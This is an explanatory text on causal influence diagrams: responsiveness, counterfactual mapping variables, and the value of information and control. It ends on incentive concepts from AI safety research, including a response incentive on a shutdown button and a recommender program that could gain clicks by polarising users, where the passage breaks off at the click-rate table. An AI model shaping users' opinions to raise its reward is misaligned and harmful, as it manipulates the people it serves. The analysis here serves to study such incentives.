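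A directed path from a decision to a variable doesn't guarantee that the decision affects the variable. Consider someone deciding whether to smoke and what to eat, and suppose that smoking affects lung cancer, diet affects cardiovascular health, and a gene affects both outcomes. No path leads from smoking to cardiovascular health if the diagram includes the gene, but if the gene is left out, the diagram needs arrows from both smoking and lung cancer to cardiovascular health. This is because lung cancer is a collider between smoking and the gene. Among people with lung cancer, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to have the gene, so knowing whether they smoke helps predict their cardiovascular health. Cardiovascular health is now a descendant of smoking even though, by assumption, smoking doesn't affect it. The diagram still meets the 1994 definition, which forbids missing arrows but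 allows superfluous ones.

Shachter and Heckerman (2010), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, turned the blocking theorem into the definition of a causal diagram. They call a diagram causal if x is unresponsive to the decisions whenever no directed path leads from them to x, and unresponsive in worlds limited by Y whenever every such path passes through Y. They make only a weaker claim about the converse, that descendants of the decisions are "usually" responsive.

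### Winning a bet on a fair coin

The probabilities alone cannot show whether a variable is responsive. In Heckerman and Shachter's example, someone bets on the toss of a fair coin, and the person tossing it doesn't know the bet. The chance of winning is one half for either bet, so winning is independent of the bet. But however the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses. The bet changes the result in every state, so winning is as responsive to the bet as it could be.

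A diagram with nodes for the bet, the coin and the win has arrows from the first two into the third. If the modeller leaves out the coin, an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because the two are probabilistically independent. Winning then has no parents and is not a descendant of the bet, so it passes both graphical tests, but it fails the test that matters because the bet affects whether the agent wins. The two-node diagram summarizes the probabilities correctly, but it is causal in the 1994 sense only if the modeller adds the arrow from the bet to the win.

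An experiment that assigned bets at random and recorded only wins would not reveal the problem, because about half the bets would win in either group. Responsiveness concerns what would have happened on the same toss with a different bet. Heckerman and Shachter accept that this is a counterfactual question. They report that, in their experience, decision makers are comfortable answering questions of this restricted kind.

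The example depends on the coin being exactly fair. If it landed heads 60% of the time, a bet on heads would win more often than a bet on tails, and even an ordinary influence diagram would need the arrow. Shachter and Heckerman note that others often assume that a variable independent of the decisions is also unresponsive to them. That assumption rules out such exact balances.

The opposite inference is safe. If x is unresponsive, then the choice alone is no evidence about x, so x is independent of the decisions. (Heckerman and Shachter set information links aside here. Once the doctor follows a policy based on the test, the treatment is of course evidence about the test result.)

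The difference also matters for Pearl's background variables. In a model of the bet without the coin, "win" should not be a background variable, even though it has no causes in the model and is independent of the bet. Changing the bet would change it, so counterfactual calculations, which hold background variables fixed, would give the wrong answer. Heckerman and Shachter (1995), in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, note that Pearl appears to require only independence, but conclude from a careful reading that his background variables must also be unresponsive to interventions.

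### A mistake in the 1994 paper

When other variables are held fixed, unresponsiveness no longer implies independence. The 1994 paper claimed that if x is in F(D | C), then x and D are independent given C. In 1995 Heckerman and Shachter rejected this claim, using the drug recommendation example. They imagined a factor, such as a gene, that affects how patients react to both the advice and the drug.

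Suppose that half of all patients take the drug whatever the doctor recommends, and that it cures all of them. The other half follow the recommendation. The drug cures half of these patients, and none of them recovers without it. If the doctor recommends the drug, everyone takes it and 75% recover. If the doctor recommends against it, only the patients who always take the drug do so, and all of them recover. The recovery rate among patients who take the drug therefore depends on the recommendation, even though the recommendation affects recovery only through drug-taking.

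The blocking theorem doesn't use the false claim, but a partial converse in the 1994 paper does. The converse concerns diagrams whose missing connections capture every independence in the probabilities. In these diagrams, according to the paper, x must be responsive to the decisions even with C held fixed if C leaves some directed path from the decisions to x unblocked. The proof begins by inferring conditional independence from membership in the conditional fixed set.

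The drug example contradicts the result itself. If the diagram has no node for the gene, it needs an arrow from the recommendation straight to recovery, because the two are dependent given drug-taking. Conditioning on drug-taking cannot block that arrow, yet recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation in states limited by drug-taking. The 1994 paper's rule for reading causes off a graph relies on this result, so its proof has the same gap. The converse holds when C is empty, because a variable that is unresponsive to the decisions without any such limit is independent of them. In a diagram that captures every independence, descendants of a decision are therefore responsive to it.

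### What an agent can observe before acting

Heckerman and Shachter's observation principle is that before making a decision, an agent can observe only variables that are unresponsive to that decision. Suppose the doctor could read an infected patient's health score before choosing whether to treat, and it was 80. The doctor could then withhold treatment, which would make the score 20 and contradict the reading, so there can be no score to read until the doctor has chosen.

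Decision analysts sometimes check whether they have defined a variable clearly by asking whether a clairvoyant who can see the past, present and future could state its value. Even the clairvoyant could tell the doctor only that the score will be 80 with treatment and 20 without.

For the decision whether to treat, the variables in the medical example fall into three of four possible cells:

| | Exogenous to the treatment | Responsive to the treatment |
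|---|---|---|
| Known when choosing | Test result | (none possible) |
| Unknown when choosing | Infection, type of sample | Health score |

An agent could in principle observe an exogenous variable before choosing, even if it doesn't in practice. A better test might reveal the infection before the doctor decides, but no test could reveal the health score by then.

Some apparent exceptions to the empty cell come from using one name for two variables. Heckerman and Shachter point out that the number of eggs in the bowl before the cook acts is a different variable from the number in the finished omelette. The cook can count the first, which is unresponsive, but not the second. Similarly, G stands for whether the patient is infected when the doctor decides. The drug may clear the infection within a week, but infection status a week later would need its own node.

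Confident predictions can also be apparent exceptions. A doctor who knows the patient is infected, and who fully intends to treat, can be certain the score will be 80. The doctor infers this from the infection, the table of scores and the plan to treat, but could still change the plan.

The rule against cycles, which excluded a link from the health score to the treatment, enforces the observation principle whenever the diagram is causal and has an arrow wherever the decision makes a difference. The coin diagram without the coin lacks an arrow from "bet" to "win", so adding a link from "win" to "bet" would create no cycle. The rule would therefore allow people to observe whether they have won before they bet, which is impossible.

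*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) has a similar requirement in a different mathematical framework. An agent can observe an event only if its options are orthogonal to the event, which roughly means that no common underlying factor helps to determine both. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent can see what is in a box whose contents depend on a prediction of its choice, but by this definition it doesn't observe the contents.

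### Exogenous to one decision and not to another

When there are several decisions, the same variable can belong in different cells of the table for different decisions. In the version of the medical example with two decisions, the doctor decides whether to order the test (B), reads the report (R), and then decides whether to treat (A). When the doctor chooses B, the report is unknown and responsive, because ordering the test affects its contents. When the doctor chooses A, the report is known and exogenous. So is B, since the doctor can no longer change whether they ordered the test.

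Heckerman and Shachter handle this by holding the other decisions fixed. They define a variable x as unresponsive to a subset D′ of the decisions D if x is unresponsive to D in states limited by the remaining decisions, D \ D′. With B fixed, the report is the same whether or not the doctor treats, but it still changes with B when A is fixed.

A variable can also become exogenous without becoming known. In the pig example, the first injection affects whether the pig is sick in the second month. By the time the farmer decides on the second injection, the pig is already sick or healthy, so its condition that month is exogenous to that decision. The farmer still has only the vet's tests as evidence of that condition.

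Holding later decisions fixed can hide an effect that an earlier decision has through them. If the doctor treats the patient either way, ordering the test makes no difference to the health score. But suppose the doctor plans to treat only after a positive report. An infected patient whose sample would test positive then scores 80 if the doctor orders the test and 20 if not. The score is therefore unresponsive to the test decision B when the treatment decision A is held fixed, but responds to B when A follows the plan. Heckerman and Shachter mention plans that mix observations with actions, but leave them for later work.

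### Does genotype cause anything if nobody can alter it?

Whether a variable is exogenous also depends on which decisions are available. In Shachter and Heckerman's diagram of the drug example, the patient's genotype affects both drug-taking and recovery. If the doctor can only assign a treatment, the genotype is unresponsive. If the doctor can also offer gene therapy, it becomes responsive, even though nothing about the genes or the drug has changed.

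On Heckerman and Shachter's definition, this also changes what the genotype causes. They prove that a chance variable can be a cause only if it is responsive to the decisions. An unresponsive variable is the same under every choice, so holding it fixed has no effect, and a minimal set of causes would leave it out. Without gene therapy, the genotype therefore causes neither drug-taking nor recovery. Similarly, the infection is not a cause of the health score with respect to the doctor's treatment, even though it can make a difference of 80 points.

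An obvious objection is that people's genes affected their health long before anyone could alter them. Heckerman and Shachter concede that this consequence of their definition "may seem unappealing", but in their conference paper they argue that if nobody can affect genotype, there is little point in asking whether it causes recovery, and a decision maker saves effort by not asking. They also say that the decisions need not be available in practice, so anyone who wants to know whether genotype causes recovery can imagine a therapy that alters it and ask what would happen.

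They see it as an advantage that the imagined action must be named. Their example is the claim that a person's sex causes breast cancer. Someone may believe that changing a person's chromosomes at conception would affect whether that person gets the disease, but that surgery at birth would not. For someone who believes this, sex causes breast cancer with respect to the chromosome change but not the surgery, and the claim is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies the action.

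The reply works as a definition, but it makes facts about genes depend on the details of imaginary treatments. In Shachter and Heckerman's own example, if the gene therapy has a side effect on recovery, genotype and drug-taking together are no longer a cause of recovery, because the therapy can change recovery while both stay the same. Gene therapy and drug-taking together are a cause instead. Someone who wants to know what the gene does must therefore imagine a therapy without side effects, and recognising one takes some prior knowledge of what affects recovery.

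Philosophers have had a similar debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, manipulability theories start from the idea that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way is a way of changing E. Price and Peter Menzies argued that our notions of cause and effect are essentially connected with our ability to intervene. Other versions define an intervention as any suitably exogenous causal process, which, in the encyclopedia's words, "has no essential connection with human action". A random mutation could count as an intervention, so genes could have had effects before people were able to manipulate them. But these versions use "causal" in the definition of an intervention, which is the circularity that Heckerman and Shachter wanted to avoid.

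Everitt and colleagues follow Pearl in not requiring that the agent be able to carry out the interventions in their diagrams. The arrow from infection to health score represents what would happen if something changed the infection, even if the doctor can't change it. On either view the infection is exogenous to the treatment, so the dispute affects what we may call a cause but not what the doctor should do.

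Imagining extra decisions has a limit, which Heckerman and Shachter illustrate with gas in an insulated cylinder with a movable top. If the top moves freely, placing weights on it sets the pressure and the volume adjusts, so pressure is a cause of volume. If we instead fix the top at a chosen height, we set the volume and the pressure adjusts, so volume is a cause of pressure. The two sets of decisions can't both be available at once, because the top can't be both free to move and fixed.

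The definition of cause alone does not determine these directions. For a given body of gas, each pressure goes with exactly one volume, so with the weights as the decision, holding either variable fixed also fixes the other, and each counts as a cause of the other. The directions come from what the agent can set directly. If the agent is unsure how much gas is in the cylinder, choosing a weight still settles the pressure but leaves the volume uncertain, and the reverse is true if it chooses a height.

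## How does a diagram hold uncertainty about what an action would do?

The doctor in the medical example knows what treatment would do to an infected patient and to a healthy one, and is unsure only which kind this patient is. Often an agent is also unsure what its action would do in the case at hand. A drug may cure some patients and not others, for reasons nobody has identified. A diagram with an arrow from the drug to recovery can record that 60% of patients recover with the drug and 50% without it, but these rates don't show whether the drug would make a difference to a particular patient.

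Heckerman and Shachter represent this uncertainty with a separate variable for how the patient would respond to the drug. The doctor's choice can't change this variable, so it is unresponsive to that choice, like the infection. A doctor who doesn't know what the drug would do is then uncertain about a fact that doesn't depend on the choice.

### Mapping variables

A patient can respond to the drug in four ways:

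| Type | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | recovers | doesn't recover |
| Hurt | doesn't recover | recovers |
| Always recovers | recovers | recovers |
| Never recovers | doesn't recover | doesn't recover |

The patient's type is a mapping variable. The values of a mapping variable x(Y) are the possible functions from Y to x, so Y and x(Y) together determine x. Here, the doctor's choice and the patient's type together determine whether the patient recovers.

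Some mapping variables describe things that people can inspect. Heckerman and Shachter give the example of an inverter, a logic circuit component that should turn high voltage into low and low into high. The mapping from its input to its output is the inverter's condition, and an engineer can find it by trying both inputs. A doctor can't do the same with a patient's type, because the patient either takes the drug on this occasion or doesn't. But before choosing, the doctor could run a test that might give some evidence about the type. The 1994 paper describes a hypothetical test that measures how susceptible a person's lung tissue is to cancer in the presence of tobacco smoke.

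### Converting a diagram to canonical form

A diagram is in canonical form if every variable that responds to the decisions is a descendant of a decision, and every descendant of a decision is a deterministic function of its parents. All the uncertainty then lies in variables that don't respond to the decisions. The medical diagram is in canonical form because the infection and the treatment together determine the health score. A diagram with only the drug and recovery is not in canonical form, because recovery remains uncertain after the doctor has chosen.

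The 1994 paper uses a slightly narrower version, Howard Canonical Form, which Ronald Howard developed to calculate what information is worth. Heckerman and Shachter convert an influence diagram to this form in four steps:

1. Look for arrows from responsive variables to unresponsive ones. If there are any, redraw the diagram with the unresponsive variables first in the order.
2. Add arrows until the diagram is causal in the 1994 sense, so that the decisions can change a variable only through its parents.
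3. For each responsive variable x, let Y be those of its parents that are decisions or responsive variables. Add the mapping variable x(Y), and make x a deterministic function of Y and x(Y). Redirect the arrows from x's other parents to x(Y).
4. Decide which of the unresponsive variables, including the new ones, depend on each other, and add arrows between them.

For the bet on a fair coin, the diagram with nodes only for the bet and the win has no arrow, so step 2 adds one from the bet to the win. Step 3 adds a mapping variable with four values: the agent would win only by betting heads, only by betting tails, with either bet, or with neither. Exactly one bet wins on any toss, so "either" and "neither" have probability zero. "Only heads" and "only tails" have probability one half each and correspond to the two ways the coin can land, so the mapping variable represents the coin that the original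 diagram left out.

Step 4 matters when something outside the diagram affects several responses. Suppose a gene affects how smoking changes both a person's risk of lung cancer and their cardiovascular health. If the gene has its own node, step 3 adds arrows from it to both mapping variables. If it doesn't, the mapping variables are still correlated, and the diagram needs an arrow between them.

### The number of mappings

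If x has r possible values and its causes have q joint values, there are $r^q$ mappings from causes to x, because each of the q combinations can lead to any of the r values. For one drug and a yes-or-no recovery, there are 2² = 4 mappings. If recovery can be full, partial or absent, and the doctor chooses among three doses of one drug, with or without another drug, there are 3⁶ = 729. The mapping variable then needs 728 independent probabilities, while the plain diagram needs 12 for recovery, two for each of the six treatments.

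The agent's beliefs can reduce the number. In the example of a doctor who recommends for or against a drug, Heckerman and Shachter keep twelve of the sixteen conceivable states:

| Patient's reaction to the recommendation | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Complier: takes the drug only if the doctor recommends it | helped, hurt, always recovers, never recovers |
| Defier: takes the drug only if the doctor recommends against it | helped, hurt, always recovers, never recovers |
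| Always takes the drug | recovers, doesn't recover |
| Never takes the drug | recovers, doesn't recover |

This lowers the number of independent probabilities from 15 to 11. If a doctor also believes that nobody defies the recommendation, eight states remain, and adding the belief that the drug hurts nobody leaves seven.

The last two rows have only two responses each because the recommendation never changes what these patients do. If a patient would take the drug in any case and recovers, "helped" and "always recovers" give the same outcome under every recommendation. The mapping from drug-taking to recovery is then not well defined, since Heckerman and Shachter require the state and the decision to determine every variable. They therefore allow a mapping variable to have a chance variable as its input only if the model contains a decision that can set that input directly. One such decision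 is to give the drug without the patient's knowledge, provided the drug has no placebo effect.

Step 3 also reduces the number of probabilities needed by leaving unresponsive causes out of the mappings. If a gene affects both the reaction to the recommendation and the response to the drug, the canonical diagram needs 13 probabilities: one for the gene and, for each of the two mapping variables, three with the gene and three without it. Pearl's structural equations would make the gene an input to each mapping, so each mapping variable would have 16 values instead of four, and the total would rise to 31.

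Mapping variables play much the same role as the background variables, or disturbances, in Pearl's equations. Heckerman and Shachter show that Pearl's model is a special case of canonical form if every variable has an intervention that can set it directly. Each disturbance is then a mapping variable. Pearl requires disturbances to be independent, whereas mapping variables can be correlated, but a modeller can usually remove the correlation by adding a node for the common cause.

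Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper, reach the same variable by starting from the disturbance. Their example is Bob, who usually goes to parties that Ann attends. The disturbance might include whether his parents have grounded him and whether he is angry with Ann. Each combination of such factors, however many there are, gives one of four functions from Ann's attendance to Bob's, so a variable with four values, which Balke and Pearl call a response-function variable, can replace them all. The type of sample in the medical test, which could be always positive, correct or always negative, is also a response-function variable.

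### Two models of the same drug

The recovery rates of 60% with the drug and 50% without it don't determine how common each type of patient is. Both of these models fit:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Hurt | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always recovers | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Never recovers | 0.4 | 0 |

In both models, the recovery rate with the drug is 0.6, made up of the patients it helps and those who always recover. The rate without it is 0.5, made up of the patients the drug would hurt and those who always recover. In model 1, the drug helps one patient in ten and harms nobody. In model 2, it changes the outcome for nine patients in ten, but the harm to some largely offsets the benefit to others. Both models have the same plain diagram, and in both, a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's type should give the drug.

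In model 2, a doctor who knew the type could give the drug only to patients it helps, and everyone would recover. Knowing the type would therefore raise the probability of recovery by 0.4. In model 1 it would make no difference, because the drug never does harm and the doctor can give it to everyone.

The models also differ in what they imply about patients whose outcomes are already known. Suppose a patient went without the drug and didn't recover, and the decision not to treat had nothing to do with the patient's type. This patient must be of the "helped" or the "never recovers" type. In model 1, these types have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, so the probability that the drug would have worked is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In model 2, nobody is of the "never recovers" type, so the drug would certainly have worked.

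If h is the proportion of patients the drug helps, the two recovery rates fix everything else:

$$\text{hurt}=h-0.1,\qquad \text{always}=0.6-h,\qquad \text{never}=0.5-h$$

None of these can be negative, so h lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and models 1 and 2 are the two extremes. Knowing the type is worth h − 0.1, which is the proportion of patients the drug hurts. The probability that the drug would have worked for the untreated patient is 2h. A larger randomised trial would estimate the two recovery rates more precisely, but even exact rates would not determine h.

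### What would have happened otherwise

For larger diagrams, Heckerman and Shachter answer such questions by copying part of the diagram. The original part represents what happened and the copied part represents the alternative. They copy the decisions and all the variables that respond to them, and give each copy the same deterministic function as its original. They keep a single version of each unresponsive variable, which feeds into both parts, because a different decision wouldn't have changed it. They then enter what they know about the actual case in the original part and the alternative decision in the copied part, and calculate the probability of the result by the usual rules.

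For the untreated patient, the original copy has "no drug" and "no recovery", and the new copy has "drug". Both copies share the patient's type. The failure to recover rules out two types, so the new copy uses only the remaining ones. Copying the plain diagram in the same way would give the wrong answer in both models, because the plain diagram has no type node to connect the copies. The probability that the drug would have worked would stay at 0.6 despite the patient's failure to recover.

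Heckerman and Shachter's own question is whether a patient who took the drug after the doctor recommended it, and recovered, would also have recovered if the doctor had recommended against it. With the proportions from the earlier example, the patient belongs either to the 50% who always take the drug and recover or to the 25% who follow the recommendation and recover only with the drug. Only the first group would have recovered anyway, so the probability is 0.50/0.75, or two thirds.

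The same calculation can sometimes guide a real decision. Heckerman and Shachter consider a person who hasn't smoked for a year and hasn't developed lung cancer, and who wants to know the risk of starting now. If the person's way of responding stays the same over both years, the new copy of the diagram can represent the coming year. If our untreated patient falls ill again with the same type as before, the drug has a 20% chance of working in model 1 and is certain to work in model 2. A trial on such patients could distinguish the models, but only if types are stable from one illness to the next.

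Even without that assumption, data can narrow the answer a lot. Balke and Pearl invented a court case in which the company that markets an antacid called PeptAid mails free samples to a random 10% of households in a city. A study records who takes PeptAid and who develops an ulcer in the following month:

| | Received a sample | Received no sample |
|---|---|---|
| Took PeptAid, ulcer | 14% | 32% |
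| Took PeptAid, no ulcer | 17% | 32% |
| Didn't take it, ulcer | 67% | 4% |
| Didn't take it, no ulcer | 2% | 32% |

Mr Smith received a sample, took it and developed an ulcer. To find out whether he would have developed one without the sample, we must assume that a sample affects ulcers only by changing whether people take PeptAid. We used the same assumption to rule out four states in the treatment example.

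Because the company chose households at random, the table implies that 67% of the whole population would avoid PeptAid and get an ulcer if they received a sample, and 32% would avoid PeptAid and stay healthy if they received none. Nobody can belong to both groups, because a sample can't change whether someone gets an ulcer if they wouldn't take PeptAid either way. The groups therefore cover 99% of the population. Mr Smith took PeptAid, so he is not in the first group. People like him make up 14% of the population, and at most 1% of the population is outside both groups. So at least 13 out of 14 of them, or 93%, are in the second group and would have stayed healthy if the company had sent them nothing.

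This is compatible with PeptAid being good for people on average. Balke and Pearl calculate that it lowers the risk of an ulcer in the population by at least 15 percentage points.

### Does a patient have a type if nobody can observe it?

The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected to this kind of reasoning. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he argues that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different treatment, or test assumptions about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. In the drug example, the proportion of patients helped is one such assumption.

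Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. This person needs two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one with aspirin and one without. The better choice is the one with the smaller expected loss. A model that includes both outcomes for the same headache also needs a correlation between them. If the logarithm of the duration has variance σ² with or without aspirin and the correlation is ρ, the effect of aspirin on that logarithm varies between headaches with variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Aspirin changes the duration of every headache by the same factor if ρ is 1, but its effect can differ greatly from one headache to the next if ρ is 0. The decision doesn't depend on ρ, which can't be determined from any data.

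The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) accepts part of this criticism. A trial can refute a claim about a single treatment, such as that 60% of patients would recover with the drug. But no trial can refute a claim about how patients' outcomes with and without treatment are related, unless the claim conflicts with the separate recovery rates. In the drug example, those rates imply only that the drug helps between 10% and 50% of patients.

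Heckerman and Shachter also agree with Dawid about ordinary choices. In their longer 1995 paper, they say that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions under uncertainty, and that canonical form is needed for counterfactual questions. Dawid concedes that some counterfactual logic seems unavoidable in judging what caused an outcome that has already occurred, as in a lawsuit. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

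The value of knowing a patient's type lies between these cases, because it concerns a future decision but depends on the mix of types. It is the most that any test of the type could be worth. But to decide whether to use a particular test, the doctor needs only the recovery rates for each result, which a trial can measure. Suppose half of all patients carry a certain gene. Carriers always recover with the drug and never without it, while the others recover 20% of the time with it and always without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, and testing for the gene is worth 0.4. A plain diagram with a node for the gene is enough to work this out. The mapping variable is more useful before anyone has found such a gene, when the doctor wants to know how much finding one could be worth.

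There is also disagreement about whether the type exists. Heckerman and Shachter say that a clairvoyant could always observe it, which assumes that each patient would respond in a definite way to either treatment. According to *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), this makes sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics determine the whole future. Even then, events after the treatment can affect the result. If a patient's recovery depends on a chance infection the following week, the "type" that the patient supposedly has on the day of the decision must include that infection.

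Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that the type can be fictitious even in a deterministic world. A simple version of his argument uses a dial with three positions, which turn a light red, green or blue. Suppose the dial has no finer states than these three positions. A model that records only whether the dial is at red is probabilistic, because the light may be green or blue when the dial is not at red. A mapping variable would make this model deterministic by specifying, even when the dial is at red, which colour the light would have been had the dial not been at red. That would require two different ways for the dial to be at red, and by assumption there is only one.

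Dawid concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless in such cases. Beckers instead proposes that if a model includes every cause of its variables and some chance remains, the outcomes under different actions should be independent of each other. The proportion of patients helped by the drug would then be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the probability that the drug would have worked for the untreated patient would be 0.6. Copying the plain diagram also gives 0.6, which is correct if no hidden factor connects the two copies. Beckers thinks that people can establish that a model is this complete mainly for systems they have built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. A patient has many unrecorded traits that could affect recovery with and without the drug, so the recovery rates alone show only that the probability that the drug would have worked is between 0.2 and 1.

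## Which variables would the agent gain by observing or controlling?

In the infection example, the doctor's best expected score is 86.6 with the test and 76 without it. The difference of 10.6 points is the test's value of information.

In general, the value of information of a variable X is the difference between the agent's best expected utility with an information link from X to the decision and its best expected utility without one:

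$$\mathrm{VoI}(X)=V^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to A})-V^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to A})$$

$V^*$ is the expected utility of the best policy. X can't be a descendant of the decision, because a link from X to the decision would then create a cycle. Decision analysts also call the value of observing X the value of clairvoyance, and express it in money. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) notes that, strictly speaking, a difference in expected dollar values only approximates it.

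The value of an observation depends on what else the agent can see:

| What the doctor already sees | Best expected score | Gain from adding the test | Gain from adding the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 10.6 | 18 |
| Test result | 86.6 | | 7.4 |
| Infection | 94 | 0 | |

A doctor who sees the infection treats exactly the infected patients, and the test can't improve on that.

The zero in the table follows from the graph alone. Suppose the doctor sees both the infection and the test. Knowing the treatment blocks the path T → A → U. Every other path from the test to the health score has a fork at the infection, so knowing the infection blocks it. The test is therefore worthless to this doctor, whatever the error rates, infection rate and health scores are.

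Nilsson and Lauritzen's graphical test for unnecessary links works the same way. Everitt and colleagues call an observation X requisite if this test doesn't rule it out, that is, if

$$X\not\perp \mathbf{U}_A\mid (\mathrm{Pa}(A)\cup\{A\})\setminus\{X\}$$

where $\mathbf{U}_A$ contains the utility nodes that are descendants of A. In a diagram with one decision, X can have positive value of information if and only if X is requisite once we add the link X → A.

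A variable can meet this condition without affecting the utility or being correlated with the utility's causes. Suppose the type of sample has its own node, with an arrow to the test result. The type is independent of the infection, so by itself it is worth nothing to the doctor. But the test result is a collider between the two, so a doctor who sees the result can use the type to interpret it. If the sample gives the correct result, which happens 70% of the time, the doctor learns whether the patient is infected. If it always gives the same result, the doctor learns nothing and should not treat. The expected score is 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 76 = 88.6, so the type of sample is worth 2 points to a doctor who has the test.

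### Possible value and actual value

The graphical criterion for value of information is both sound and complete. It is sound because observing a variable that it rules out never helps the agent, whatever the model's parameters, and complete because observing any variable that it doesn't rule out helps the agent in at least one model with the same graph.

Soundness follows from d-separation. Suppose X is not requisite and the agent has a best policy that uses X. The agent could pick one possible value of X and always act as if it had observed that value. X provides no information about the utility given the action and the other observations, so the new policy does just as well.

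Completeness is a weaker guarantee, since it only means that some model with the same graph gives X a positive value. The clinic with a 10% infection rate has the same graph as the original, but its doctor should treat no one whatever the test shows, so the test has no value. Similarly, if young patients score five points more than old ones with or without treatment, age helps to predict the score. The criterion doesn't exclude age, but age has no value here because it never changes the best decision.

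Completeness doesn't follow immediately from the properties of d-separation, because an open path between X and the utility means only that the two are dependent in some model, and that dependence might not affect the best action. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999 overlooked this gap. Their own proof constructs a model in which the agent needs X.

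The construction starts with two paths that must exist if X is requisite. One runs forwards from the decision to a utility node. The other connects X to that utility node and stays open given the action and the other observations. In the simplest case, the second path has no colliders, and one variable on it is a fair coin toss. The other variables on that path copy the result to X and to the utility node. The variables on the first path copy the action. The utility is 1 if the action matches the coin and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that sees X always gets 1, while one that doesn't can only guess and averages 0.

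If the second path has a collider, the construction uses two coins. X shows the first coin, and the action must match the second. The agent observes the collider, or a variable that copies it, which shows only whether the two coins agree. If the agent also observes X, it can work out the second coin. Otherwise it can only guess, because it doesn't know how either coin landed. Longer paths need more coins, and every variable off the paths stays constant.

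### Value of control

The value of control is the gain in the agent's best expected utility if it can also choose how a variable X gets its value:

$$\mathrm{VoC}(X)=\max_{\pi,\,g}\mathrm{EU}(\pi;\,f_X\to g)-\max_{\pi}\mathrm{EU}(\pi)$$

The notation $f_X\to g$ means that a new function $g$ replaces the structural function of $X$. This is a soft intervention because $g$ can use the same parents as the old function.

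If a doctor who has the test could also set the infection to "absent" for every patient, nobody would need treatment and everyone would score 100. Controlling the infection is therefore worth 100 − 86.6 = 13.4 points. Controlling the test result is worth 7.4 points, because the doctor could make every result match the infection. Fixing the result at "positive" or "negative" would be worth nothing, because the doctor would lose the information in it.

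The minimal reduction of a graph is what remains after deleting the information links from observations that are not requisite. A variable can have positive value of control if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from it to a utility node. The test meets this condition through T → A → U. If the doctor also sees the infection, the test is no longer requisite, so the minimal reduction lacks the link T → A and controlling the test has no value.

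An agent may benefit from observing or controlling a variable even if it cannot do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it. Similarly, a pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the sensors were beyond repair. To predict behaviour, this paper and work by Everitt and colleagues define two narrower concepts that account for what the agent can observe and affect.

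### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if, in some setting of the background variables, changing X would change the action. The agent has a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

The infection has a response incentive although the doctor never sees it. If we made an infected patient healthy before the test, and the sample gave the correct result, the test would come back negative instead of positive and the doctor would not treat. A diagram allows a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision, so X must affect an observation worth using.

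Everitt and colleagues give an example of a variable that has a response incentive but no value of information. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, an applicant's race affects which school they attend, the school affects their education, and their education affects their grades, while gender has no effect on grades. There is a response incentive on race, because a different race could have meant a different school and so a different prediction. But race has no value of information, because observing it would not improve the prediction once the program knows the school.

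If the university removes the school from the program's inputs, both answers reverse. Race no longer affects any input worth using, so the response incentive disappears. But race can now have value of information, because a program that later gained access to race, or to something closely correlated with it, could use that information to predict grades better.

The example is about counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision stay the same if a sensitive attribute such as race were changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on the attribute exists exactly when every optimal policy is unfair in this sense. In other cases designers may want a response incentive, such as on a shutdown button.

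Response incentives and value of control depend on the direction of the causal arrows, but value of information doesn't. Replacing G → T with T → G in the medical diagram leaves the joint distribution and the values of information unchanged. But the reversed diagram has no directed path from the infection to the treatment, so the response incentive on the infection disappears. It also implies that printing "negative" on every report is worth 9.3 points, because fewer patients would be infected. This is why Everitt and colleagues tightened Heckerman and Shachter's definition of a causal diagram.

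### Instrumental control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the effect of its action on X matters for its utility. To isolate this effect, take an optimal policy and the action it chooses, and then consider a different action d. Find the value that X would have had under d, written $X_d$. Now keep the original action but give X the value $X_d$, and compute the expected utility. The incentive exists if this differs from the original expected utility:

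$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_A]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}_A]$$

The inequality must hold for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, for some observations $\mathrm{pa}_A$ that can occur and some alternative action d.

The doctor has no instrumental control incentive on the infection, even though controlling it would be worth 13.4 points. The treatment decision doesn't affect whether the patient was infected, so $X_d$ equals X and the utility doesn't change. In general, a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

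Everitt and colleagues' main example is a program that recommends posts to a user and gets a reward for clicks. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and the posts and the later opinions together affect the clicks. Suppose the user is moderate at first, political posts make the user polarised, and neutral posts have no effect on opinions. The click rates might be as follows:

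| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 50% | 30% |
| Political posts | 40% | 70% |

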